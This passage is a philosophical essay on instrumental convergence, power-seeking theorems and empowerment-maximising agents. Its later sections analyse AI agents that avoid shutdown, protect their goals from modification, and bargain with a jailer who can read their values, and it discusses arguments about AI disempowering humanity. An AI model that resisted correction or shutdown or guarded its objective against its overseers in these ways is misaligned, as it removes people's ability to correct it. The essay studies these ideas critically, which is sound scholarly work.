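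A third career becomes useful if the second is insecure. Suppose that music has an even chance of closing, whatever happens to law. Law and music together are then worth 7.9, and adding a secure place on the farm raises this to 8.5. If careers are insecure enough, a student who cares only about a wall could have reason to keep up as many of them as someone who loves having choices.

Kreps's student kept her options open because she did not know what she would want. This student will always want the same thing, but she doesn't know which careers will stay open to her. If the law school confirms her place on Thursday, she no longer needs music as an option. If it turns her down, she needs music but no longer needs farming. She needs only one career, so the others are worth keeping only until she knows which one it will be.

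### Good's theorem

Suppose the student must choose between law and music today, and that choosing either closes the other. Law is worth 7, allowing for the risk that her place falls through, and music is worth 6, so she chooses law. But if she can first phone the admissions office and learn for certain whether the place will fall through, she can choose law if it is safe and music if it isn't, which is worth 8.8 on average. The call is worth 1.8, the same as the fallback was, because in both cases she ends up in music if law fails. If the last place in music has already gone, the call is worth nothing, since she would choose law whatever she heard.

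The statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. If *e* ranges over the answers the student might hear, with probabilities p(*e*), and *a* over the things she can do, then

Σ p(*e*) × max U(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ p(*e*) × U(*a* | *e*)

The left side is the case where the student hears the answer and then picks the best act, and the right side is the case where she picks one act in advance. The left side cannot be smaller, because she can always ignore the answer and do what she would have done anyway. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts this in terms of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Free information never removes any of the lotteries an agent can bring about, and it may add some. For instance, the student can get a 70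 per cent chance of 10 with a 30 per cent chance of 6 only if she makes the call.

Information is almost never free, as Tarsney acknowledges. The theorem also relies on the agent's being able to ignore what it learns. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, describes an agent for which this fails. It wants only paperclips, and it always picks the act that it would be most glad to learn it had picked. An infallible predictor will later ask it for one paperclip. He has already given it 100 if he foresaw that it would agree, and none if he foresaw that it would refuse. It can now pay 90 to avoid finding out whether it received them. If it stays ignorant, it will hand over the paperclip, because doing so is good evidence that it has the 100. If it finds out, handing over the paperclip is only a loss, so it will refuse, and he will have foreseen the refusal. By paying for ignorance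 it ends up with 9 paperclips instead of none. It could have had 99 by finding out and handing over the paperclip anyway, but, like Ulysses, it can't rely on itself to make that choice later.

### Resources and instrumental convergence

We can only do these calculations if we know what the agent wants. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that we can predict some of what an intelligent agent will pursue even without knowing its final goal. Survival and resources, for example, would help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would probably pursue both. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. He and Omohundro were worried about powerful artificial agents, but the idea is close to Gewirth's claim that a mountain climber and a tomato grower need the same general goods.

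In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent with a fixed utility function in a world divided into regions. Some of the agent's actions require resources, which it can take from one region and use in another. They observe that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action" and so never do harm in the model, but have positive value only if the agent's best plan uses them. They also prove that the agent will exploit a region whenever doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses, and those resources improve the agent's best plan by more than the value it places on the region. If the student values her uncle's wood at 1, and its timber would let her raise another 3 for the wall, she will fell the wood.

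An agent like this wants freedom of action as a means to its objective. It has a reason to acquire more whenever more would improve the result, which can look very much like (7). But that reason ends once the agent has all the resources its best plan requires.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their model has a finite number of states and a set of actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent maximises its total reward over time, discounting later rewards at a rate γ between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, and one with γ near 0 cares about little beyond its next step. The power of a state *s* is

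Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where V\* is the highest total an agent can get starting from *s*, R(*s*) is its reward for being there already, and the average runs over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out what the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, so that the figure stays finite for very patient agents.

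If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of ½. A state has a power of ⅔ if the agent can go on to settle in whichever of two states it prefers, including the current one, because ⅔ is the average of the higher of two draws. For a patient agent, the power is ¾ with three such states to choose from and ⅘ with four. Each added option increases power, as expected from (5), but by less than the one before. This is essentially Kreps's formula again, with the goals that different agents might have replacing the tastes that one agent might acquire.

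Power in this sense depends on which goals we average over. Turner and colleagues point out that if we are certain an agent's only reward lies in a dead end, the dead end has the most power. To explain in what sense it has less power than a state with many exits, they look at what happens under *most* reward functions.

### One exit or three

Suppose a school has two exits. The left one leads to law, and the right one leads to a college whose students can go into music, farming or veterinary medicine. Nobody can come back through either exit. If we know nothing about what a student wants, we might treat the value of each career to her as an independent draw from the same distribution. Each of the four careers is then equally likely to be the best for her, so the probability that the best one lies behind the right exit is three quarters.

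The student who is raising money for the wall knows that law would bring in 10, music 6, veterinary medicine 5 and farming 4, so she takes the left exit. It would be a mistake for her to go right just because most students would do better there.

Turner and colleagues reach a more general result, which does not need independent draws. It requires a kind of symmetry, in which the futures behind one exit include a copy of the futures behind the other once we swap some labels. In the example, if an assignment of values makes the left exit better, exchanging the values of law and music makes the right exit better. So for every assignment that favours the left, there is at least one that favours the right. They prove that, among all the ways of rearranging a given set of values, those that favour the side with fewer options never outnumber those that favour the other side. There are 24 ways to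 assign 10, 6, 5 and 4 to the four careers, and 18 of them favour the right exit.

The symmetry condition alone guarantees that at least half of the rearrangements favour the larger side or neither side. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli show that this guaranteed share grows with the number of symmetries. It rises to three quarters in a small environment with one dead end and three other states in which the agent could stay. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of final positions, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

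These results about end states apply to a very patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward. An agent with γ = 0 picks whichever of the two possible next states it likes better, regardless of what lies beyond them. If the rewards of those states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to choose either state.

Even a patient agent may have no reason to take the route with more power. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one route leads to a place from which an agent can reach any of three end states, and another leads directly to a place from which it can reach only two of them. With independent, uniform rewards, the first place has a power of ¾ and the second ⅔. But the first route is optimal in only one draw out of three, because it is a detour whenever the agent's favourite is one of the two end states it can reach directly.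 Similarly, a foundation year might keep law, music and farming open, while a shorter course leads only to music or farming. If a student is equally likely to want any of the three most, there is a two-in-three chance that she should skip the foundation year. If she valued her options as an end, she would have some reason to take it whichever subject she wanted most.

### Larger sets of lotteries

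The proof relies on a model in which an agent collects rewards as it moves from state to state. Tarsney wants a more general result, so he allows any finite decision tree and any utility function over final outcomes. He considers a *random agent*, which maximises the expected value of a randomly generated utility function. The process that generates the function must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities, and assign zero probability to the agent being indifferent to everything. Tarsney then compares positions by the sets of lotteries the agent could bring about from each.

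If one set contains everything in the other and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. It can't do worse with the larger set, because it could still bring about anything in the smaller one, and under some utility functions it does strictly better. If neither is better, it picks at random. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense. An agent that no longer exists can bring about only one lottery, and a surviving agent could presumably bring about the same one by doing nothing.

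Tarsney gets a much stronger result when the larger set extends the smaller in every direction. The agent can then improve on any lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. A random agent therefore chooses the larger set with probability 1, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Money and energy come close to giving an agent this kind of power, though they are rarely useful for everything.

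Both comparisons require one set to contain the other, which was also Sen's condition for ranking opportunities. Real choices seldom meet it, since each usually closes something that another would leave open. Tarsney therefore also lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing, as Turner and colleagues do with states. An extra option may then make no difference to what a random agent does. Suppose that going up gives a ½ chance of A, a ⅓ chance of B and a ⅙ chance of C. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries:

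- ⅓ for A, ½ for B and ⅙ for C
- ⅙ for A, ⅔ for B and ⅙ for C

The first of these is the upper lottery with A and B swapped, so going down offers a copy of what going up offers, plus another option. But agents go up if they prefer A to B and down if they prefer B to A, and a random agent is equally likely to do either. The extra option doesn't change this, because it only gives more of B to agents that would go down anyway. A random agent is again more likely to choose the larger set if that set extends a relabelled copy of the smaller one in every direction.

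Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions could correctly predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to ½, leaving ⅙ for each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, can expect 1 from the first position and ⅚ from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, can expect ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second. So we can't tell which position a random agent would probably choose without knowing whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

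This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to support (7) by showing that more power is useful for any goal. To apply that claim, we would need to know which of two positions gives more power, and that often depends on the goals.

Tarsney thinks his results are most informative about agents that have a good chance of getting absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But in a world of many agents, where even the strongest has limited power and seeking more is risky, he thinks we may learn little from convergence. Pursuing power can also prevent an agent from having things it wants, such as a quiet private life.

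### Choices that lead to more choices

Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are sampled at random. He finds that such an agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and, in many cases, to keep its present desires. He also finds a bias towards choices that leave it more options later.

Suppose there are five prizes, one a day. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. On the fifth day it must take the last one. A *resolute* agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Only one of the five plans takes the first prize, so if all the plans are equally likely to be best, the agent waits on the first day with a probability of four fifths. A *sophisticated* agent works out what it will want to do later and decides with that in mind. It compares the first prize with the best of the other four, and it too waits with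 a probability of four fifths. In both cases the agent waits because the prize it wants most is probably still to come. If it already knows that it wants the first prize most, it takes that prize and gives up every later choice.

Gallow denies that this is a bias towards power or survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with at least one round, so an agent with random desires will probably play. This shows that an agent can risk all its later choices for a chance at more. But the example depends on treating the safe option as the end of all choosing. A person who stops playing can normally expect far more choices than one who continues.

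A reader of Gallow's draft raised a more serious objection, that most agents with random desires would begin by improving their technology or gathering resources, because these would give them more control later. Gallow replied that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two complete plans. He added that plans that begin with better technology may be more numerous, which would make agents more likely to favour one of them, but may also leave more to chance, which would make agents less likely to do so. He didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader answered that almost every agent's best plan might still begin in the same way, and that neither effect arises if the technology works predictably and leaves the number of available actions unchanged. Gallow's claim about pairs of plans is compatible with the reader's claim about first steps. Suppose an agent can raise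 or lower the level of a lake by 1 metre, or by 10 metres if it first buys a better pump. Half of all agents want the lake as high as possible, and the other half want it as low as possible. Half would then prefer "buy the pump and raise the lake" to "lower the lake by 1 metre", and half would prefer the reverse, but all of them should start by buying the pump.

Gallow's doubt is fair for many inventions, but not for a pump that works as described. Such a pump increases the agents' freedom to obtain what they want, even though it need not give them more options, since each can still only raise or lower the lake. The instrumental case for greater ability is therefore stronger than the case for more options.

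### Being helped by power and pursuing it

Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, likewise separates two claims that Bostrom's definition conflates: that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents are likely to *pursue* those things. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

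He adds that arguments for catastrophe need a third, much stronger claim, that agents would pursue such things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish it. An agent with more power in their sense is better able to achieve its goals, which might be to help people or save whales.

The student who cares only about the wall has none of Thorstad's scruples. Suppose a bank robbery would bring in 20 units if it succeeded, and that she would go to prison and raise nothing if it failed. With a 30 per cent chance of success, the robbery is worth 6 to her, which is less than the 8.8 she can get from law with music as a fallback, so she doesn't do it. With a 50 per cent chance, it is worth 10, so she does. For her, too, money can be useful without her having reason to pursue it, but only because of the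 risks, drawbacks and alternatives. If her fixed objective had also included other people's welfare, she might have refused at any odds.

Thorstad also questions whether we can learn much about how any agent will behave by counting reward functions. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents tend to avoid being shut down because shutdown is a single state with no exits. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can do only harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If a sensible agent would instead see that these states are much alike and care about them equally, then we can't assume that an agent avoids shutdown just because there are more states elsewhere. Counting options leads to the same mistake in the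 student's case, where it implies that she could greatly expand her freedom by applying to forty law schools.

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements of his values will favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

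This reply is weaker when we don't know an agent's goal or how it came to have it. Rearrangements then represent our ignorance, and Turner and colleagues say they are describing what to expect without prior information. They acknowledge that designers usually try to give a system good goals. But a commitment depends on what a particular agent already values. Even if most other goals would favour keeping an option, that gives the student no reason to keep it if her own goal doesn't.

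### Where the two students part

While law is uncertain, she may behave much like the original student, who values her freedom as an end. Both keep up the cello, look after their health and judgement, and phone the admissions office. Neither has a reason to refuse a place at the vet school if it comes with no cost and no deadline. The student who cares only about the wall may even collect more options than the other. If her careers are insecure enough, she might train as a vet, which someone who honours her own freedom and already has three good careers need not do.

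The two students differ from Thursday, when the law school confirms the place. If keeping music open has any downside, the student who is raising money drops it and loses nothing she cares about. The other student may drop it too, but she has to count that as a loss.

Suppose a rich man then offers the student with the fixed objective 12 units for the wall in return for a lifetime of service, under a contract she can never leave. Mill thought no court should enforce such a contract. She signs because 12 is more than 10. She needs no options after that, because she could not use them to raise more for the wall. The original student might also sign if she cared enough about the wall, but the money would have to outweigh the loss of both her freedom and a career in law.

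An agent with a fixed objective gathers even its resources in order to use them up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of zeros and ones, in which an agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, permanently ruining that digit, or use a unit to turn a zero into a one. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns almost everything, provided there are enough zeros elsewhere to turn into ones. In the regions it does care about, it leaves at most a single zero. By then it has hardly anything left to do. The student treats her options in the same way. In her last working year she will sell the cello and give up her place on the farm if anyone will pay for it, because neither can earn much for the wall in the time she has left.

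## An agent whose fixed objective is freedom itself

The student raising money for the wall sells her last options because she wants the wall more, but an agent whose only final goal was to have options would never sell them for that reason. Step (1) is true of this agent by construction, because its makers made freedom the one thing it values as an end, and it can't reason its way to valuing anything else. Computer scientists have built simple agents of roughly this kind, which required a numerical measure of how much freedom an agent has.

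### What an agent can bring about

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a number in *Empowerment* (2005) and called it empowerment. They pointed out that Othello players do better on average when they have more moves available. Money similarly gives a person more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee. To measure what these cases have in common, they borrowed from communication theory, which measures how much information a sender can get through to a receiver. They treated the agent as the sender and its own later sensor readings as the receiver. If an agent can reliably bring about four situations that it can tell apart, it can send itself any one of four messages, which amounts to 2 bits of information. If all its actions lead to the same situation, it can send itself no information, and its empowerment is 0.

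The formula is

E = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

where A is a sequence of *n* actions and S is what the agent senses after the last of them. H(S) is how uncertain S is beforehand, and H(S | A) is how uncertain it remains once we know the actions. The maximum runs over all the probabilities with which the agent might pick its actions. In a deterministic world the actions settle everything, so H(S | A) is 0. H(S) is then largest when all the situations the agent can reach are equally likely. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show, this makes E the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of situations it can reach.

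If we count only careers, a student with one career open has 0 bits, a student with four has 2, and a student with eight has 3. Each extra career adds something, as (5) claims, but the fifth adds 0.32 bits and the hundredth less than 0.02. The total still has no ceiling, so an agent that maximises it always gains from another option. Unlike Turner and colleagues' measure of power, this measure doesn't average over goals.

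The formula also separates what may happen to an agent from what it controls. Suppose a careers office draws lots between law and music for anyone who applies for either, and does the same with farming and veterinary medicine. The student could end up in any of the four careers, so H(S) can be as high as 2 bits. But she can choose only which pair to enter, and the two careers in that pair remain equally likely after she applies. H(S | A) is therefore 1 bit, and her empowerment is only 1 bit.

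An agent's sensors determine which options count as different. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put an agent on an endless grid, where it can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it stands. They then add a box that the agent can push. If the agent can see the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because it can now produce some 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If it can't see the box, its empowerment is still 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it moves the box just as far. Similarly, law at York and law at Leeds would count as one option for an agent whose sensors registered only its career, and as two for an agent that could also tell which city it was in. This avoids the absurdity of counting forty law schools as forty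 options for some agents, but only because someone has already decided what their sensors should register.

### Dead ends and horizons

Klyubin and colleagues also put the agent in a maze of 100 squares. In one step, it can reach five squares from an open spot but only two from a dead end, where it can stay or go back. In five steps, it can reach 11 squares from the worst places and 46 from the best. An agent that prefers higher empowerment therefore leaves dead ends and heads for well-connected squares without being told that dead ends are bad. It also has reason to avoid death. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) explains that every action in a terminal state leads to the same state, so empowerment there is zero.

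How far ahead an agent looks can reverse its choice, even when its objective stays the same. Suppose it can sign up with a job agency or take a training course. The agency offers four jobs next year, each for life. The course offers no choice next year but leads to sixteen careers the year after. Looking one year ahead, the agent gets 2 bits from the agency and 0 from the course, so it signs up with the agency, and a year later it has no options left. Looking two years ahead, it gets 2 bits from the agency and 4 from the course, so it takes the course.

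A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. If the agent in the maze looks 100 steps ahead, it can reach every square from every other, so it has log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, wherever it stands, and no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because gods who can do anything must take on limited powers before their actions make a difference. Similarly, in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), looking 32 steps ahead on another grid gives nearly the same value on every square. By contrast, an agent that planned five steps ahead in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explored only its own neighbourhood.

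### Options it never uses

The problem of exercise is worse for this agent than for the student. Suppose the job agency lets it put off choosing indefinitely. While it waits, it can reach five situations, the four jobs and remaining undecided, so it has 2.32 bits. Taking a job would reduce that to 0. It will therefore wait forever unless it finds somewhere with more options. In the maze, it would walk to the best-connected square and stay there.

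This follows because empowerment measures what an agent *could* do. To calculate it, we imagine the agent choosing its actions to send as much information as possible through the channel. Salge and colleagues stress that an agent driven by empowerment does not actually act that way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about a robot that measures a person's empowerment. The robot uses the imagined behaviour only to score her situation, not to predict what she will do.

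Such an agent may still be very active. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes agents in Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. The agent that maximised its potential empowerment quickly collected many materials, used a crafting table to make tools, and learned to stay alive, though it behaved differently from an agent trained only to survive. It gave up wood to get a tool because the tool let it do more. But the paper reports that the agent used its empowerment only when it switched to a separate set of skills. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* likewise uses empowerment to prepare an agent and then gives it a task. In both cases, the designers had to add something for the agent to use its options on.

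The agent is also indifferent to what its options are like. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such an agent could get stuck flipping a switch with many settings, much as some people get hooked on computer games. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the arithmetic supports it. A dial with 1,024 settings gives an agent that can read it 10 bits, while sixteen careers give it only 4. By this measure, Raz's man in the pit would be very free if he had such a dial. According to the paper, changing the agent probably won't solve the problem. It suggests changing the agent's surroundings instead, for instance by making the switch less reliable the longer the agent plays with it.

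A designer could instead reward the agent for using its options. The maximum occupancy principle does this by favouring an agent that keeps doing different things in different places. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, such an agent wandered widely and switched often between food sources when it had plenty of energy, and went straight for food when it was running low. It doesn't hoard options, but it is open to Kymlicka's complaint about valuing the exercise of choice without limit, because it would join the orchestra, and later leave for the farm, just to have done each.

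### The serious man and the adventurer

The agent that maximises empowerment accepts (1) and something like (5) and (6), so it is committed to (7). It is less clear whether it values what philosophers have meant by freedom. It values being able to bring about many situations, and the closest philosophical sense of freedom to this is having a wide range of options. It has no freedom to choose, because it never sets its own ends. In De Beauvoir's terms, it could spend its life keeping its options open without ever having a project.

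De Beauvoir's "serious man" treats his values as ready-made things he found in the world, and so avoids the anxiety of having chosen them. He "puts nothing into question". A military man considers the army useful and a colonial administrator considers the highway useful, but neither asks what it is useful for. She thinks this makes the serious man dangerous, because an administrator who has made an idol of his highway will sacrifice the lives of the people who have to build it.

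On De Beauvoir's account, an agent can be serious in this sense even about freedom, because seriousness doesn't depend on which ends a person pursues. She says that a fashionable lady can be as serious as an engineer. She also says that freedom is "not a ready-made value which offers itself from the outside", but for an agent with a fixed objective, it is. The agent's makers could have given it the objective of making paperclips instead, and it would have pursued that just as seriously.

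The comparison is unfair to the agent in one respect, because the serious man deceives himself. He gives himself his values and has to keep hiding this from himself. De Beauvoir compares him to a woman who reads a love letter and pretends to forget that she sent it to herself. An agent with a fixed objective didn't give itself that objective. It more closely resembles the child in her account, who finds a world of values already in place and is not dishonest in accepting them. But the argument that she and Sartre gave for willing freedom starts from a person who is the source of her own values, so it doesn't give such an agent a reason to will freedom, even though the agent happens to want it.

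De Beauvoir's adventurer resembles the agent even more closely. He loves action for its own sake and doesn't care what he achieves by it. She considers this very near to a genuinely moral attitude, but the adventurer ignores other people's freedom. He also needs money, leisure and protection to stay free for whatever he may want next, and he begins to treat these as supreme ends and serves any regime that guarantees them. She says he confuses "a quite external availability with real freedom", and empowerment is a measure of that external availability.

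Other people matter to such an agent only insofar as they affect what it can do and perceive. Salge and colleagues report that when several such agents share a world, one can sometimes gain empowerment only by reducing another's, while in other settings selfish agents all end up with a good deal of it. In one simulation, agents could sense only how crowded each direction was. They had to stay close enough together to sense anything but far enough apart to move, and they formed elaborate moving structures. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also finds characteristic kinds of organisation in a flock and in a pair of agents joined by a tendon. But an agent that keeps its distance so that it can move is not respecting its neighbour's freedom, because it would crowd the neighbour if that gave it more options.

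### Luther's "I can do no other"

De Beauvoir assumes that an agent unable to question its objective is missing something that freedom requires. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives a reason to doubt this. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he discussed Martin Luther's supposed declaration "Here I stand; I can do no other". Luther had the strength to walk away and knew the arguments for doing so, but could not bring himself to. Frankfurt called this inability volitional necessity. He later gave the example of a mother who decides, after careful thought, that giving up her child for adoption would be best, but finds when the moment comes that she can't.

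An unwilling addict may also be unable to do otherwise, but his craving overpowers him, and he would get rid of it if he could. Luther and the mother are unwilling to act differently, and they don't want to lose this unwillingness, because it comes from what they care about most. Frankfurt thought that this kind of necessity doesn't diminish a person's freedom and may even be a condition of it. Someone who could bring herself to do anything at all would have no settled will of her own to act on.

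On this view, an agent that can't stop valuing freedom might still be free if it endorses that objective, as Luther endorsed his faith, rather than wanting to be rid of it, as the unwilling addict wants to be rid of his craving. The agent would certainly want to keep its objective, since an agent that stopped wanting options would soon have fewer. But it would then want to keep the objective only as a means to having more options. A mother who wants to go on loving her child doesn't want this merely because loving mothers raise healthier children. Frankfurt describes people who care about what they care about, but an agent can assign every situation a number of bits without having any attitude toward doing so.

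The people in Frankfurt's examples can also ask whether what they care about deserves its place, even though they can't act on another answer. The mother deliberated about giving up her child and even reached a conclusion. De Beauvoir complains that the serious man never asks, so Frankfurt's examples don't quite contradict her. An agent that could only ask how to get more options would satisfy neither philosopher, but one that could seriously ask whether freedom deserved its place, and always found that it could not will otherwise, might satisfy both.

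*Active Inference* (2026) gives a way to measure the difference. When an agent picks its actions to serve an objective, it might act in fewer ways, and its empowerment shrinks if we count only those. The paper shows this in a T-shaped maze, with an agent that likes cheese and dislikes shocks. Freedom is also an objective, so the same applies to an agent that always takes the action with the most empowerment. Except when actions tie, we can predict the one thing it will do in each situation, though it still has other options in the sense that it could take them if it chose to.

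### The option of no longer valuing freedom

If a person values all her options, she may have to preserve even the option of ceasing to value her freedom. An agent with a fixed objective can't stop valuing freedom by deliberating, but surgery, a drug or an engineer might change its objective. Suppose an agent with four careers open also has a pill that would remove its concern for freedom. If it can tell whether it has taken the pill, it now has five situations it can bring about, and its empowerment rises from 2 bits to 2.32. Suppose taking the pill would make it settle into one career for life, leaving it with 0 bits. Then it should keep the pill but never take it. If it might swallow the pill by mistake with probability *p*, its expected empowerment from keeping the pill is 2.32 × (1 − *p*) bits, so it should throw the pill away if *p* is more than about 14 per cent.

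The student has a better reason than this to keep such an option. If by freedom she means her capacity to set her own ends, and freedom is one of those ends, then making herself unable to reconsider its place among them would take away part of what she values, even if she doesn't expect to change her mind. Keeping the option is consistent with Mill's refusal to enforce a contract of slavery. The slave loses nearly all his later choices, whereas someone who stops valuing her freedom still has the same careers open to her and may come to value it again.

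De Beauvoir claims that nobody can deliberately will herself unfree, which seems to rule this option out. She adds that freedom can't deny itself, because it would then deny that anything could have a foundation. The student would be using her freedom if she decided to take the pill, but she could do that without valuing freedom as an end. On De Beauvoir's view, the student could stop valuing freedom through laziness or cowardice, but she could not coherently make it her project to stop. That is probably too strong, unless one already accepts that every other value depends on freedom for its justification.

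*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) sets out the standard argument that an agent with a fixed objective will protect it. An agent that makes paperclips and is thinking of switching to thumbtacks will judge both goals by its current one. It asks which goal will lead to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be the old one. An agent that values only its freedom would likewise ask which goal will leave it with the most options. The answer is usually to go on valuing freedom, because a later self that loved music, for example, would give up law and farming for the cello.

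This holds only as far ahead as the agent looks. If it looks five steps ahead and its later self wouldn't start giving up options until the sixth step, it has no reason to refuse the pill.

### The timing problem

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. Suppose again that the student's freedom depends on applying to law school by Friday. She takes the pill on Thursday, stops caring about her freedom, and lets the deadline pass. She could still apply when she stopped caring, so she never had the end while having failed to take the means to it, and she has not violated the means-end principle. Philosophers call this the timing problem. Those who press it agree that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that giving it up is irrational.

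The obvious reply is that the student went wrong on Thursday. When she reached for the pill, she still valued her freedom and knew she would apply only if she continued to value it. Continuing to value it was therefore a necessary means, and she chose not to take it. Defenders of the timing problem answer that means-end rationality allows someone to set herself up to fail at an end she will no longer have by the time she fails. Their critics say the irrationality must lie in neglecting the means, not in failing, because a person can take every necessary means and still fail through bad luck, or neglect them all and be rescued by someone else.

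The critics are right about where the fault would lie, but on the wide reading of the means-end principle there may be no fault, because the student gives up the end. At least in this case, she can't give up her freedom as an end *for the sake of* her freedom. She needs some other reason, and as a person with many values she may have one. Perhaps her concern for freedom has made her anxious for years and she would like some peace.

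An agent with a single fixed objective has no other reason to appeal to, so what it does depends on how it scores the future. If it judges every later day by the goal it has now, it will refuse the pill, because taking it scores badly. If it judges each day by whatever goal it will have on that day, it has no reason to protect its present goal. It would do best if someone rewrote it to want something it is certain to get, which resembles Epictetus's advice. Some critics of the timing problem think that an agent of this second kind doesn't really have goals, because having a goal partly means caring whether it is achieved. Others reply that an end pursued for its own sake need not work like a human desire. They add that we can't learn what rationality requires from an agent that keeps its goal only because it can't change it.

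### The jailer who can read values

Even an agent that judges the whole future by its present goal should sometimes change that goal. Miller and colleagues take up three such cases that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had listed. The agent may want its goal to have a particular form, it may need the memory that the goal takes up, or it may want to influence others who can see what its goal is. Miller and colleagues develop the last case. For instance, if an agent visibly changes its goal so that it hates to break promises, others can trust it to reward them for treating it well, much as lenders can trust a company that they can sue.

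This works only if the change improves the outcome by the old goal, the agent cares how others treat it, and they can at least partly observe what it values. Behaving as if it had the new goal would not be enough, because in these cases others respond to the goal itself. Suppose an agent that wants only to have options is in prison, and its jailer can read its values and will release it only if it comes to love music more than its freedom. In its cell it can do only one thing, so it has 0 bits. Outside, it would soon join an orchestra and settle into a life with 1 bit. It should therefore stop valuing freedom as its end in order to have more freedom. If the cell had a dial with eight settings, the agent would have 3 bits there and should stay in prison.

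Such bargains are rarer among people, who usually can't change their values on demand or prove that they have. The bargains would also be dangerous for the agent. Miller and colleagues imagine one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. Each agrees to value both equally so that they can trust each other. Then they meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By the values they now hold, peace and a great many thumbtacks are worth having no paperclips, so they agree. The agent that began by wanting only paperclips ends up wanting to be rid of them, even though each change looked like an improvement at the time.

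A prisoner that valued only its freedom could end up choosing captivity in the same way. To get out of its cell, it changes its goal so that it cares equally about its own freedom and its jailer's peace of mind. Later the jailer says that he would sleep better if it were back inside and glad to be there, and the prisoner could then agree to return and to change its goal again. It could guard against this by including a condition in the first change that it would never accept a later one that conflicted with its original goal. But a jailer who could read that condition would have less reason to let it out.
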